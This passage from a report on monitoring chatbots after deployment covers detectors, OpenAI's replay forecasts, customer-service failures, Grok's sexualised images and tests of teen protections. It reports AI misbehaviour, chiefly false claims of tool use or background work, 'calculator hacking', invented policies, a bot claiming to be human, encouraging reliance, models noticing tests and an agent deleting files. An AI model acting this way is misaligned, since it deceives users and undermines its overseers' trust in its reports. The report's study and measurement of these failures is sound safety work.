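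One of the WildChat results looks wrong. The cascade reportedly flagged 1.5% of replies, while the judge alone flagged 0.4%. The cascade flags a reply only if the judge also flags it, so its rate should not be almost four times as high.

The researchers also ran the cascade on 6,237 chatbot replies from a study of conversations linked to delusions. It flagged 14.9% of them, and the flags came in clusters. After a reply that encouraged the user to stay for the chatbot's sake, the next reply was about seven times as likely as average to do the same. A company could set an alarm for repeated flags instead of reacting to each one. However, the clusters may arise because some conversations contain many such replies throughout, so they do not show that the chatbot's behaviour got worse over time.

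In conversations with Replika companions, the AI judge working alone flagged more than a quarter of replies for claiming a body, mostly because they contained role-play stage directions describing physical actions. It is unclear how many of these flags were errors. A sample of the cascade's flags suggested that about a quarter were wrong. Nobody has labelled all the replies in these real conversations, so the share of the behaviours that the detectors caught is unknown. The study also did not follow users to learn whether the behaviours harmed them.

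The list of eight behaviours doesn't include confirming a false belief, so a detector could miss ChatGPT's assurances to Brooks that his discovery was real. It would also miss the spreadsheet macro. OpenAI's judges can find failures that nobody has listed, but only when the user is unhappy. Using both methods would still miss cases where a chatbot politely misinforms a satisfied user.

### Turning discoveries into tests

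OpenAI now tests its models for false promises of background work. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol made so few of these promises that OpenAI had trouble measuring how easily a monitor could detect them. In September, OpenAI reported a broader test of false statements during coding tasks, including claims of ongoing work. In that test, GPT-5.6 Sol made misleading statements about four times as often as the newer GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI does not say whether its search for unhappy users led to either test, and it had already used a similar list of misbehaviours in December 2025.

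A user's correction can also supply the right answer for a future test. OpenAI keeps a set of conversations in which people flagged factual errors, and checks whether each new model repeats those errors. GPT-5.6 Sol repeated them significantly less often than GPT-5.5, but made only slightly fewer factual errors overall. Known mistakes may be easier to fix than a model's general tendency to make mistakes.

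OpenAI could do the same with the spreadsheet conversation. The user's complaint shows what they meant, so OpenAI could test a new model by giving it the original request and checking whether it asks before deleting rows.

### Replaying past conversations with a new model

In the replay method of Williams and colleagues, an unreleased model writes the next reply in past conversations. This produces forecasts that OpenAI can check after release. The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their final forecasts before looking at the results, although the model was already in use by then.

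According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 per 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7.

Replay correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 large changes in the rate of prohibited content, while the difficult prompts in OpenAI's usual tests correctly predicted 7. Three of the six changes that the difficult prompts missed concerned extremism. Every model had a perfect score on the extremism prompts, so they could not show any change.

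Replay did less well against a simple forecast that assumes the new model will misbehave as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, it was no better overall on the measure the researchers chose in advance. Its estimates were closer for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed most, which a company most needs to know about. The table shows five of the 20 behaviours, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
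|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Claiming background work | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, but it did not predict that emotional reliance would more than double. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The actual rate was 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the real product. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the product, no forecast would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5.

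Replay can also reveal new failures. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that an automatic search of replayed conversations would have discovered it before release. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because calculator hacking was the only significant new misbehaviour they knew of in ChatGPT during the period.

All these comparisons measure whether the forecasts agree with later grades from the same AI judge. If the judge overlooks a kind of harm both before and after release, the forecast will look accurate.

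Replay also cannot use the signal that exposed the spreadsheet macro, because the conversation stops after the new model writes one reply. Nobody runs the code or waits for the promised work. Early experiments with several replies did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

OpenAI has since used replay in its release decisions. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it forecast that prohibited sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and that bad answers about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. It judged the increase too small to change the model's overall risk. OpenAI counted a change as significant if chance would produce one that large less than 10% of the time, and did not adjust for making many comparisons. About one in ten behaviours that had not changed would pass this test by chance. OpenAI could not fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the replay software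 in the meantime.

Newer models may also be better at recognising a replay. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases, compared with 0.76% in the original conversations. Coding tasks are harder to imitate than ordinary chats because another model has to simulate the tools. Astra had about half as many serious flags as GPT-5.6 Sol, and the gap remained when OpenAI excluded cases where either model showed such awareness.

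Outside researchers can replay public conversations instead. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried this in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* with about 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. Their estimates were typically within a factor of about three of the real rates in ChatGPT, but errors were about 37 times larger for behaviours connected with tools and longer tasks, including false promises of background work. Sheahan and Carroll could measure these errors only because they had OpenAI's private data, so an outsider using the method on another company's chatbot would not know how far to trust the result.

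## Customer service chatbots run by ordinary companies

Most companies with a chatbot are deployers that rent a model and add their own instructions and documents. They rarely have a research team to study the chats, but unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, they know the right answers to questions about their own business. An airline wrote its own refund policy, so it can check whether the chatbot describes that policy correctly. In each of the three cases below, the company could probably have found the error in its own records, but customers exposed it first.

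### Air Canada's bereavement fares

On 11 November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. According to the site's chatbot, customers who had "already travelled" could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The chatbot's answer linked to a page stating that customers could not claim the discount after travelling. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the discount on 17 November.

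Moffatt and Air Canada exchanged emails for months. On 5 February 2023 Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Three days later an employee admitted that the answer contained "misleading words" and wrote that the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. They still could not agree on a refund, and the dispute went to British Columbia's small-claims tribunal.

The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) treats the claim as one of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed a duty of care and carelessly made an inaccurate or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what a chatbot told people. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" because the chatbot was part of the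 airline's website. Air Canada also pointed out that the correct rule was on the linked page. Rivers replied that customers have no reason to trust one part of a website more than another, or to check one against the other. He awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

The case may not be an example of AI inventing a policy, although people often cite it as one. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked, and Moffatt used it weeks before ChatGPT came out. An employee may have written the wrong answer into the chatbot's script. In that case, everyone who asked the question got the same answer, and anyone who compared the script with the bereavement page would have found the contradiction in minutes. If a language model made up the answer, Air Canada would have had to look through transcripts to find the error.

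Moffatt's application was an early sign that the chatbot was giving wrong advice. Refund clerks who only approve or reject claims will treat each mistake as the customer's error, and miss the chance to ask why several customers had the same wrong idea. Once Air Canada had the screenshot, it could also have searched its transcripts for other people who had received the same advice, but the decision does not mention any such search.

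*Emerging Risks and Mitigations for Public Chatbots* (Stanley and Lettie, 2024) reports that a New York City official cited the case as an example of what a government chatbot must not do. The city's own MyCity chatbot later contradicted city policy on basic topics and gave answers that could have led users to break the law. The city added a disclaimer and later described the launch as a period of testing.

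### Cursor's invented login policy

In April 2025, customers of Cursor, an AI programming tool, found that it logged them out whenever they switched devices. According to eWeek, when one of them asked the support team why, a chatbot named "Sam" replied by email that Cursor allowed "one device per subscription as a core security feature", but Cursor had no such policy.

The customer posted the reply on Reddit and Hacker News, where other programmers took it for an official policy change. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) describes a wave of cancellations, though nobody has published a count. According to dev.ua, a Cursor representative corrected the claim on Reddit three hours later. Michael Truell, a co-founder, then apologised and said the company had refunded the customer and would label AI-written support emails. Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its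 Usage Policy* reports that the logouts apparently came from a bug that created unwanted sessions on slow connections.

The policy that Cursor's support bot invented misled a customer and hid the bug by making the logouts seem intentional. If Cursor judged the bot by how many emails it settled without human help, this exchange might have counted as a success, because a customer who believed the policy would have no reason to write again. Anyone at Cursor who read the bot's reply would have known that the policy did not exist. Even without reading the replies, staff could have counted the emails about logouts each day, and a sudden rise would have pointed to the bug.

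### Woolworths and Olive's mother

Woolworths, Australia's largest supermarket chain, has run an assistant called Olive since 2018. *Woolworths “Angry Mother” AI Chatbot Sparks Concerns Over Misleading Responses* (Roche, 2026) reports that the company expanded Olive in January 2026 using Google's Gemini. By late February, customers had been reporting strange phone calls for about a month. RNZ's *Australian supermarket giant reins in AI assistant claiming to be human* (2026) quotes one caller who gave a date of birth and was told by Olive that its mother was born in the same year. Another person's mother reported that Olive claimed to be a real person and to remember its mother's "angry voice".

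Woolworths said that an employee had written some remarks about birthdays several years earlier to make Olive more personable, and that the company had removed them after customers complained. This explains the remark about the year of birth, but the quoted statement does not address Olive's claim to be human.

People who then tested Olive found that it also gave wrong prices for basic items. In the University of Sydney's *Woolworths' AI agent rambled about its 'mother'* (2026), Uri Gal, a professor of business information systems, treats this as a separate fault. A language model has no access to current prices unless the company connects it to a live database, and a weak connection can produce old ones. The wrong prices got less attention than Olive's remarks about its "mother", although they could cost shoppers money.

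A log review could have found both faults with little effort. Software can compare every price that Olive quotes with the shop's price that day, without any human judgement. The birthday remarks would have turned up in a small sample of calls. If one call in twenty triggered them, a random sample of 100 calls would have a more than 99% chance (1 − 0.95^100) of including at least one. However, a reviewer might have let the remarks pass because Woolworths had included them on purpose. Mediaweek's *Woolworths reins in AI helper 'Olive' after unhinged 'mother' chats* quotes the company as saying that many customers had praised Olive's personality.

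### What the deployer knows and what the developer knows

When a company rents its model, the evidence about a failure is divided between two organisations.

| Evidence | Deployer | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | Yes, if it keeps them | Depends on the contract |
| The correct policy or price | Yes | No |
| Complaints, refunds and transfers to staff | Yes | Only if the deployer shares them |
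| Changes to the model | Only what the developer announces | Yes |
| Safety tests and known weaknesses | Only what the developer publishes | Yes |
| Similar failures at other companies | Mostly from the news | Some, if it analyses business customers' traffic |

Suppose a hotel chain's chatbot starts promising free late checkout the day after the model's developer releases an update that makes it more likely to agree to requests. The hotel has not changed its instructions and doesn't know about the update, while the developer doesn't know that the hotel charges £30 for late checkout. Either company could solve the problem quickly if the other shared what it knew.

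Companies can also easily misread their own chatbot data. Few transfers to staff may mean that the chatbot answers well, or that customers give up because they cannot reach a person. From January 2027, a California rule will require businesses to try to connect customers with a person within 15 minutes or call them back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). If the rule makes staff easier to reach, transfers should become a better measure of how often the chatbot fails. Refunds are a more reliable signal, but they come late and cover only customers who ask for them.

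The same division came up at the NIST workshops on monitoring, where one participant called it "information asymmetry in monitoring". Rao and colleagues cite research showing that developers do not know how people use their models unless deployers monitor that use and report it to them. Even when both sides want to share information, doing so is difficult because logs may contain personal data and a developer may have promised its business customers not to pass on their information. Workshop participants also did not know where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw.

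### Cost, incentives and responsibility

Participants told NIST that some organisations may avoid monitoring because of its cost, and that companies have little incentive to report incidents. One said that unless customers ask for monitoring, nobody will pay for the extra feature. Others said that qualified people are hard to hire. Without them, a company may not know what to look for and may become overconfident.

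The Air Canada award shows how weak the financial incentive to monitor chatbots can be. If a company pays staff C$30 an hour to read 3,000 chats at five minutes each, the review takes 250 hours and costs C$7,500, about as much as the damages for 12 customers in Moffatt's position. But most people who lose a few hundred dollars will not spend a year pursuing an airline. If only one misled customer in twenty did, an error would have to mislead about 230 people before the review paid for itself in avoided damages. Bad publicity changes this calculation, as Cursor found, but a company cannot predict which mistake will attract it.

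Participants were also unsure who was responsible. They asked who should monitor and who should fix problems, and also, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" In a typical company, the support team reads complaints, engineers edit the chatbot's instructions, the finance department approves refunds and an outside developer controls the model, so an error can pass through all four without any of them taking responsibility for it.

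These findings come from anonymous remarks that NIST staff wrote down during discussions, so they show which problems practitioners recognise but not how common those problems are. About 42 of the 157 people at the largest workshop described themselves as deployers or distributors, while about 84 were academic researchers, and some people belonged to both groups.

### A routine for a small company

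A ferry company that wants to monitor its chatbot for harm first needs a useful log of conversations. Prakash (2026), in *Monitoring LLM Safety with BERTopic*, recommends recording the customer's message, the reply, the time, the model version and the part of the service involved, and removing personal details before analysis. The company should also record which version of its own instructions was in force and which documents the chatbot consulted, so that it has a chance of telling whether a new error came from its own edit, an outdated document or the developer's update. It also needs a separate, restricted list that links each chat to a booking, so that it can contact customers the chatbot misinformed.

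Some developers change a model without changing its name, so the version number may not reveal the change. The company can therefore ask the chatbot the same 50 questions every night and compare its answers with the correct ones. This small offline evaluation would miss most unusual failures, but it would soon show if the chatbot had started to misstate the cancellation deadline.

The next step is to check live answers against company policy. An AI judge can pick out every statement about a price, deadline or entitlement and look for a current document that supports it. It should flag answers that contradict a document, as Air Canada's chatbot did, and answers that describe a rule found in no document, as Cursor's did. The judge must also search the company's documents itself, because many chatbots write their replies from documents they retrieve. If a chatbot retrieves last year's fare rules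 and the judge checks the answer only against those, it will approve an outdated answer.

Stanley and Lettie warn that as the collection of documents grows, the chatbot becomes less likely to find everything relevant, and may misstate what it does find. They suggest giving approved, prewritten answers to high-stakes questions. For the ferry company, these might include questions about refunds, medical needs and travel with children.

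Some mistakes are easier to prevent than to monitor. Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* describes a customer who reportedly spent an hour persuading a small British shop's chatbot to issue an 80% discount code, then ordered goods worth thousands of pounds. The story rests on a social media post, but whether or not it is true, a shop can easily prevent this by setting a maximum discount in its checkout software, which will then reject anything larger regardless of what the chatbot offers.

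Staff should read a random sample of chats as well as the flagged ones, since the flagged chats contain only problems that somebody expected. If a failure occurs once in 1,000 chats, the chance of seeing at least one case among 3,000 random chats is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000)^3,000 ≈ 0.95.

This is the rule of three applied to live chats. If reviewers notice only 80% of failures, the company needs to read 3,750 chats instead of 3,000 for the same chance of finding the problem. Reading 3,000 chats in one month would take one and a half full-time employees. The company could instead spread the reading over six months, but it would learn about the problem later.

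A random sample is a poor way to find errors on rare topics. If one chat in 2,000 concerns bereavement and the chatbot answers all of them wrongly, a random sample of 3,000 chats would still have a 22% chance of missing every one. A month's traffic contains only about ten such chats, and someone could read them all in under an hour. The company should therefore sort its chats by topic and read a few from each. Prakash describes free software that sorts chats by clustering, and recommends that experts label a random sample from every cluster. Unlike Clio's method, the software can leave unusual chats outside all the clusters, and those are worth reading too. Prakash demonstrates it on 500 examples from a public dataset, in which toxic messages and attempts to trick the model are far more common than they would be on a ferry company's website.

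The company also has to decide in advance when to switch the chatbot off. Participants in the NIST workshops wanted companies to establish normal performance first and then set "deviation thresholds" that trigger a review or a correction. Suppose reviewers read 750 random chats a week and normally find about three wrong statements of policy. Chance alone would produce five or more in about one week in five, so a trigger at five would repeatedly shut down a chatbot that had not changed. A trigger at eight would go off by chance about once every year and a half, but if errors became four times as common, it would go off in the first week about nine times in ten.

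A company should not wait for a weekly count before acting on the worst failures. One confirmed case of the chatbot revealing another passenger's booking should be enough to switch it off. The delivery company DPD shut down its chatbot in January 2024, shortly after a customer who could not get help finding a parcel got it to swear and write a poem criticising the company. Many errors need only a narrower response, such as sending all refund questions to staff while the rest of the service continues. Someone on duty at the weekend needs the authority to take either step.

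Once staff confirm an error, they should search the log for everyone who received the same answer and remedy any harm without waiting for complaints. Moffatt had to produce a screenshot and win a case to get the money back, and a customer without a screenshot might have been unable to prove the claim.

### Whether monitoring tools work

Companies can buy much of this instead of building it. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) lists 60 tools, of which 24 are commercial online platforms and 22 are open source. The review, published in November, covers 94 sources about monitoring AI and other machine-learning systems in real use. Of these, 37 are academic publications and the rest are preprints, company websites and similar material.

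There is little evidence that the tools work. Of the 78 sources that present a tool or method, 45 include no formal evaluation, 24 report tests offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine evaluate monitoring in live use. Naveed and colleagues find the gap especially clear for generative AI, the kind behind modern chatbots, where most of the evidence is vendors' claims and other unreviewed material. The lack of evaluation does not mean that the tools fail, since 39 of the 94 sources are tool websites, which are unlikely to report careful trials. But a ferry company choosing between two products will usually have little evidence beyond the sellers' claims about how many errors each would catch.

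Naveed and colleagues find that monitoring software now does most of the data collection, problem detection and alerting, while people still do much of the work of deciding what to measure, investigating alerts and responding. None of the sources they reviewed covers the whole system, from the incoming data to the effects on the business and its users, and only eight cover four of the review's five layers. The sources cover effects on users and the business less than response times or changes in the data.

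A company can test a monitoring tool before buying it. Staff copy a month of old chats, change 100 correct answers into wrong ones and run the tool on the whole set. If it flags 60 of the altered answers, its recall on them is 60%. Staff then read a sample of everything else it flagged to estimate how much of reviewers' time false alarms would take. Some of the planted errors should be plausible, such as a refund deadline of 90 days where the policy allows 30, because real mistakes are often harder to spot than invented ones.

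## Failures found by outsiders: Grok images, teen safety tests and incident counts

Journalists, campaigners and academics also monitor AI products, usually without access to the companies' logs. They can count what a product publishes, pose as customers, collect news reports or read what people write on social media. These methods can expose a failure quickly, but to learn how common it is, outsiders also need to know how much people use the product, and usually only the company knows that.

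### Grok's sexualised images

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the chatbot Grok, which people can use inside Musk's social network X. On 29 December 2025 X gave users a feature for editing photos of real people. According to The Independent, it could remove their clothes, put them in bikinis or place them in sexual positions. A user only had to type a request such as "put her in a bikini", as AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) describes, and Grok posted the result on X.

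Outsiders were counting the images within a week. *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), published on 5 January by the European non-profit AI Forensics, covers more than 20,000 of Grok's images and 50,000 requests. In 53% of the images, people wore very little, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. About 2% showed someone who looked 18 or younger, according to Google's Gemini model. Common Sense Media (2026), an American group that reviews technology for families, cites a Bloomberg article of 7 January that reported thousands of "undressed" images an hour.

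On 9 January X limited the feature to paying users, and on 14 January it added technical restrictions on undressing people. Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* lists two further measures, blocking the feature where it is illegal and banning edits that put real people in revealing clothes. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, the separate Grok app reportedly still undressed people after that.

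xAI did not need sophisticated monitoring to find this problem. If about 65% of the images were sexualised, as one later estimate suggests, an employee who looked at twenty random images would have expected to see thirteen. xAI had the requests and the images from the first day, but the first restriction came after eleven days. At the average rate in that estimate, each day of delay added about 270,000 sexualised images. Limiting the feature to paying users also reduced only the number of people who could use it, and did nothing to make it safer.

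Several countries banned Grok, AFP reports, and California's attorney general announced an investigation on 14 January. The EU later banned "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people. The ban, which also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, has applied since 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*. It is part of an amendment to the AI Act that took effect in July, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The ban gives regulators clearer grounds to act, but someone still has to notice when people misuse a product this way.

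### How researchers estimated three million images

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, published the best-known estimate on 22 January. It took a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok had produced over 11 days, and sorted them with the help of AI. In the sample, 12,995 images were sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Applying the same share to all the images gives

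4.62 million × 12,995 / 20,000 ≈ 3.0 million.

The New York Times (2026) reports that the sample also contained 101 sexualised images of children. Each sampled image represents about 231 images on X, so X had an estimated 23,000 such images.

With a random sample of this size, the larger figure has a 95% margin of error of only about 0.7 percentage points, or 30,000 images. The figure for children is less certain because it is based on only 101 images, and its 95% range is about 19,000 to 28,000.

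Labelling errors could matter more. If the software wrongly labelled one in a thousand of the other images as showing a sexualised child, and no reviewer caught the mistakes, about 20 of the 101 would be false. Software can also mistake a teenager for an adult, which would make the estimate too low.

The three million figure also counts images rather than victims. One woman may appear in hundreds of them, and some users may have edited photos of themselves, because the CCDH did not assess whether people had consented. The count leaves out images that people generated privately with Grok, as heise online's *Analyses* notes.

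The New York Times estimated that Grok posted 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days, based on 525,000 images from the first week of January. One AI model identified images of women, another classified them as sexual or not, and people checked a selection by hand. The estimate works out to 200,000 images a day, compared with the CCDH's 273,000. The CCDH's figure is higher partly because it also includes men and children.

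Outsiders could make these estimates because Grok's public posts let them see both the harmful images and the total. But a company can remove this access. Marsh, head of tech research at the non-profit AlgorithmWatch, writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked the group's research on non-consensual sexual images, a problem that extends well beyond Grok.

### Common Sense Media's tests of ChatGPT for Teens

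Conversations with ChatGPT are private, so outsiders who want to study them usually have to create their own. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections and study features that it turns on for users it believes to be between 13 and 17. Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute had already been testing ChatGPT on teenage accounts that summer, so it could repeat its prompts after the launch.

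The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports on more than 4,000 prompts, about half from before the launch and half from after. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists judged in advance that 201 of 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a doctor. The Institute rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18, citing five main failures.

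| Area | What testers found after the launch |
|---|---|
| Parental alerts | More than a dozen newly linked accounts produced no alerts, even after an hour of talk about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating |
| Help in a crisis | ChatGPT offered no hotline, professional or medical resource in 26% of answers that needed one |
| Talking like a friend | When a tester said friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it answered, "You don't have to stop talking to me" |
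| Schoolwork | By deleting "@study" from a message, a teenager could leave the study mode a parent had scheduled, and ChatGPT then completed every assignment |
| Age detection | Accounts registered to 19-year-olds stayed in the adult version for a week, even when testers said they were 13 |

Other protections worked. ChatGPT refused sexual role-play, generally did not give instructions for self-harm, and advised teenagers to talk to a trusted adult in 94% of the crisis answers, up from 87%. Clinicians judged much of its crisis advice sound.

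According to *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026), OpenAI said the tests did not accurately reflect how its safeguards work in practice. OpenAI and the testers agree that teenagers can leave study hours, but disagree about whether they should be able to. OpenAI said it allowed this intentionally because it designed study hours to be flexible.

The dispute over age detection is partly about how long it takes. OpenAI said its software considers several signals besides a stated age and can take up to two weeks, during which users get some extra protection. The Institute's test lasted seven days, so the software might have recognised the testers later. But if OpenAI is right about the delay, a 13-year-old who lies about their age can spend up to two weeks without the full teenage protections.

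The dispute about parental alerts is harder to resolve. OpenAI told the Institute that a newly linked account needs about three hours before it can produce alerts, and has since added this to its help page. A spokesperson told NPR that the testers had not waited long enough (*ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards*, 2026). The Institute replied that several accounts had been linked for longer and still produced no alerts.

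In its wider testing, the Institute received four alerts, all on accounts that had discussed a range of crises. It infers that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a single conversation is. But those accounts had also been linked to a parent long enough for the link to take effect, so OpenAI's explanation fits equally well. One alert came on 28 August, three days after the second round of testing began, which suggests that an account may not need weeks of history to trigger an alert.

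The best evidence is therefore the new accounts that testers had linked for more than three hours. The Institute does not say how many there were. If there were five, and each had a 45% chance of producing an alert, the chance of getting none would be about 5% (0.55^5). The result would rule out a system that nearly always works, but not one that works a little under half the time, which few parents would find satisfactory either.

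Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). OpenAI checked a draft for factual errors but had no say over the findings. The Institute's verdict was harsh, so there is little sign that the funding made it lenient.

### What test accounts can show

Test accounts can show that a failure is possible. If one tester deletes "@study" and gets a finished essay, a teenager can avoid the restriction the same way. Alerts and crisis advice vary between conversations, so testers need many attempts to estimate how often these fail.

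Repeating the prompts before and after the launch helps show how the answers changed, but not why. OpenAI also released new default models for ChatGPT in August, and the Institute acknowledges that it cannot separate their effect from that of the teenage settings. The share of crisis answers with any resource fell from 77% to 74%, or about six of 201 prompts, which could easily be chance. The share that named a hotline fell from 33% to 23%, or about 20 prompts, which is less likely to be chance.

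Even that larger fall may not reflect what happened to real teenagers. OpenAI told Fried that its own data, from far more conversations, showed an increase in hotlines displayed to users under 18. Both claims could be true, because the change differed greatly by topic. The Institute found that after the launch, the share of ChatGPT's answers that named a hotline fell from 63% to 3% for depression but rose from 4% to 58% for substance use.

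If 70% of real crisis conversations concerned depression and 30% concerned substance use, the share of answers with a hotline would fall from 45% to 20%. If those proportions were reversed, it would rise from 22% to 42%. OpenAI knows the real proportions, but the Institute chose its prompts to cover a range of conditions. More teenagers using ChatGPT could also explain OpenAI's increase.

The fictional teenagers used in testing can also differ from real ones in ways that affect the results. A real teenager may have months of homework questions on the account, hint at a problem instead of stating it, or use voice mode, which the Institute did not test. Because no real teenager receives the answers, testers also cannot learn what happens to one after a bad answer.

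But test accounts can reveal faults that a company's own measurements may miss. Deep in a conversation about hearing voices and going four days without sleep, ChatGPT asked a tester which of two answers they preferred. An hour into a conversation about disordered eating, it asked for an app store rating. An analyst might mistake a click on either request for ordinary feedback, but a tester could see that the request should never have appeared.

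### Incident counts and the growth of AI use

Other outsiders collect reports of harm after it happens. The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers who submit news articles and other documents. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, uses software to gather incidents from the news. Rising totals may mean that AI has become more dangerous, that more people use it, or that journalists write about it more.

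Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, try to separate these explanations by estimating both harm and exposure (the opportunity for harm). They first define the question precisely, including who is at risk and over what period. In their main example, they ask how many conversations in which Americans seek support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm include a chatbot encouraging such thoughts or failing to discourage them.

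| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking this support | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Harmful responses per 100 conversations | 60 | 33 | 0.56 times as many |

The last row is the second row divided by the first. For every 100 such conversations in 2024, there were 300 in 2025, and the number of harmful ones rose from 60 to 100, so each conversation became less likely to be harmful. Mengesha and colleagues call this pattern, in which use rises but harm per use falls, "mitigating". If both rise, they call it "escalating". If use falls, they call the pattern "concentrating" when harm per use rises and "receding" when it falls.

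The researchers estimated the number of these conversations rather than counting them directly. They took OpenAI's October 2025 estimate that 0.15% of its weekly users show signs of suicidal planning or intent, and applied it to every month of both years and to all chatbots. They estimated that American chatbot users increased from about 34 million a week in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. They assumed that 60% of responses were harmful until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year. All of the improvement in the table therefore comes from the last five months.

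The percentages of harmful responses came from OpenAI's tests on difficult conversations, so they are probably much too high for ordinary ones. The trend could still be right, because if the true rates were a tenth as high in both years (6 and 3.3 per 100), the ratio between them would be the same. But the trend would be wrong if newer models improved more on OpenAI's tests than in real use, which is quite possible because OpenAI built the tests around cases that earlier models had handled badly.

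Mengesha and colleagues assumed that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. The 2024 harm figure, for example, could be anywhere from 1.2 to 4.8 million. They repeated the calculation many times with random values from these ranges. This gave a 59% chance of "mitigating" (a fall in harm per conversation), a 10% chance of "escalating" (a rise) and a 32% chance that the pattern was unclassifiable. A fall is thus about six times as likely as a rise, but the evidence may be too weak to tell. The ranges are rough judgements, so the percentages are less precise than they look.

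Raw incident counts would have been far more misleading. After the researchers removed duplicates and general articles from the OECD's results, they were left with one case from 2024, counted as one instance of harm, and three from 2025, counted as four. In the AI Incident Database, their software counted two cases of the same harm in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Nearly all of the increase came from two entries, one about OpenAI's statement on how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts.

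Most harms never reach a database. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, keep a record and report it, and then the people who run the database have to find the report and accept it. If half the remaining cases were lost at each of these six stages, only one in 64 would reach the database. A shocking chatbot reply in English is also much more likely to end up in one than a credit-scoring system that quietly disadvantages certain neighbourhoods in a poorer country.

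The method does not suit every harm. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trends for cyberattacks or deepfake scams, because attackers do not report how often they try. Comparing whole years also hides most of a brief surge, such as the one on X in the first two weeks of January.

### Early warnings on Reddit

People often complain online long before a journalist or a court takes an interest. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) looked for new harms in 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026. The researchers, most of whom work at Google, used a Google AI model to pick out 575,000 posts about harm from AI or fear of it, summarise them and sort them into 12 categories with 47 subcategories. They did not give the model an existing list of harms, so the categories came from the posts.

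To check the first step, two people read 50 posts that the model had kept and 50 that it had rejected. They found a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 0.97, so about 35 of the kept posts and one of the rejected posts were about AI harm. But the model rejected far more posts than it kept. If one in 50 of the roughly 5.1 million rejected posts was about AI harm, the model missed about 100,000 relevant posts and found about 400,000, for a recall of 80%. This estimate depends on a single missed post, so the true recall could be much higher or lower.

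Routine frustration with AI products appeared in 45% of the posts, false or inaccurate answers in 16% and psychological distress in 14%. The smaller categories are more useful as warnings. Rowe and colleagues compared their list with a taxonomy of AI risks from MIT and found several harms missing from the taxonomy, including the extra work for employees when managers adopt AI too early. Some people said they were targeted with fake nude images after a widely used AI tool made such images easy to create and post, a description that fits Grok.

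Another new category was grief over the loss of an AI companion, with about 8,500 posts. These rose sharply in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and again in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o permanently. A company that looked only for dangerous answers would have missed this harm, because it came from removing the product. Posts about AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's computer, also rose steeply in early 2026. One user returned to find an agent had deleted their home directory.

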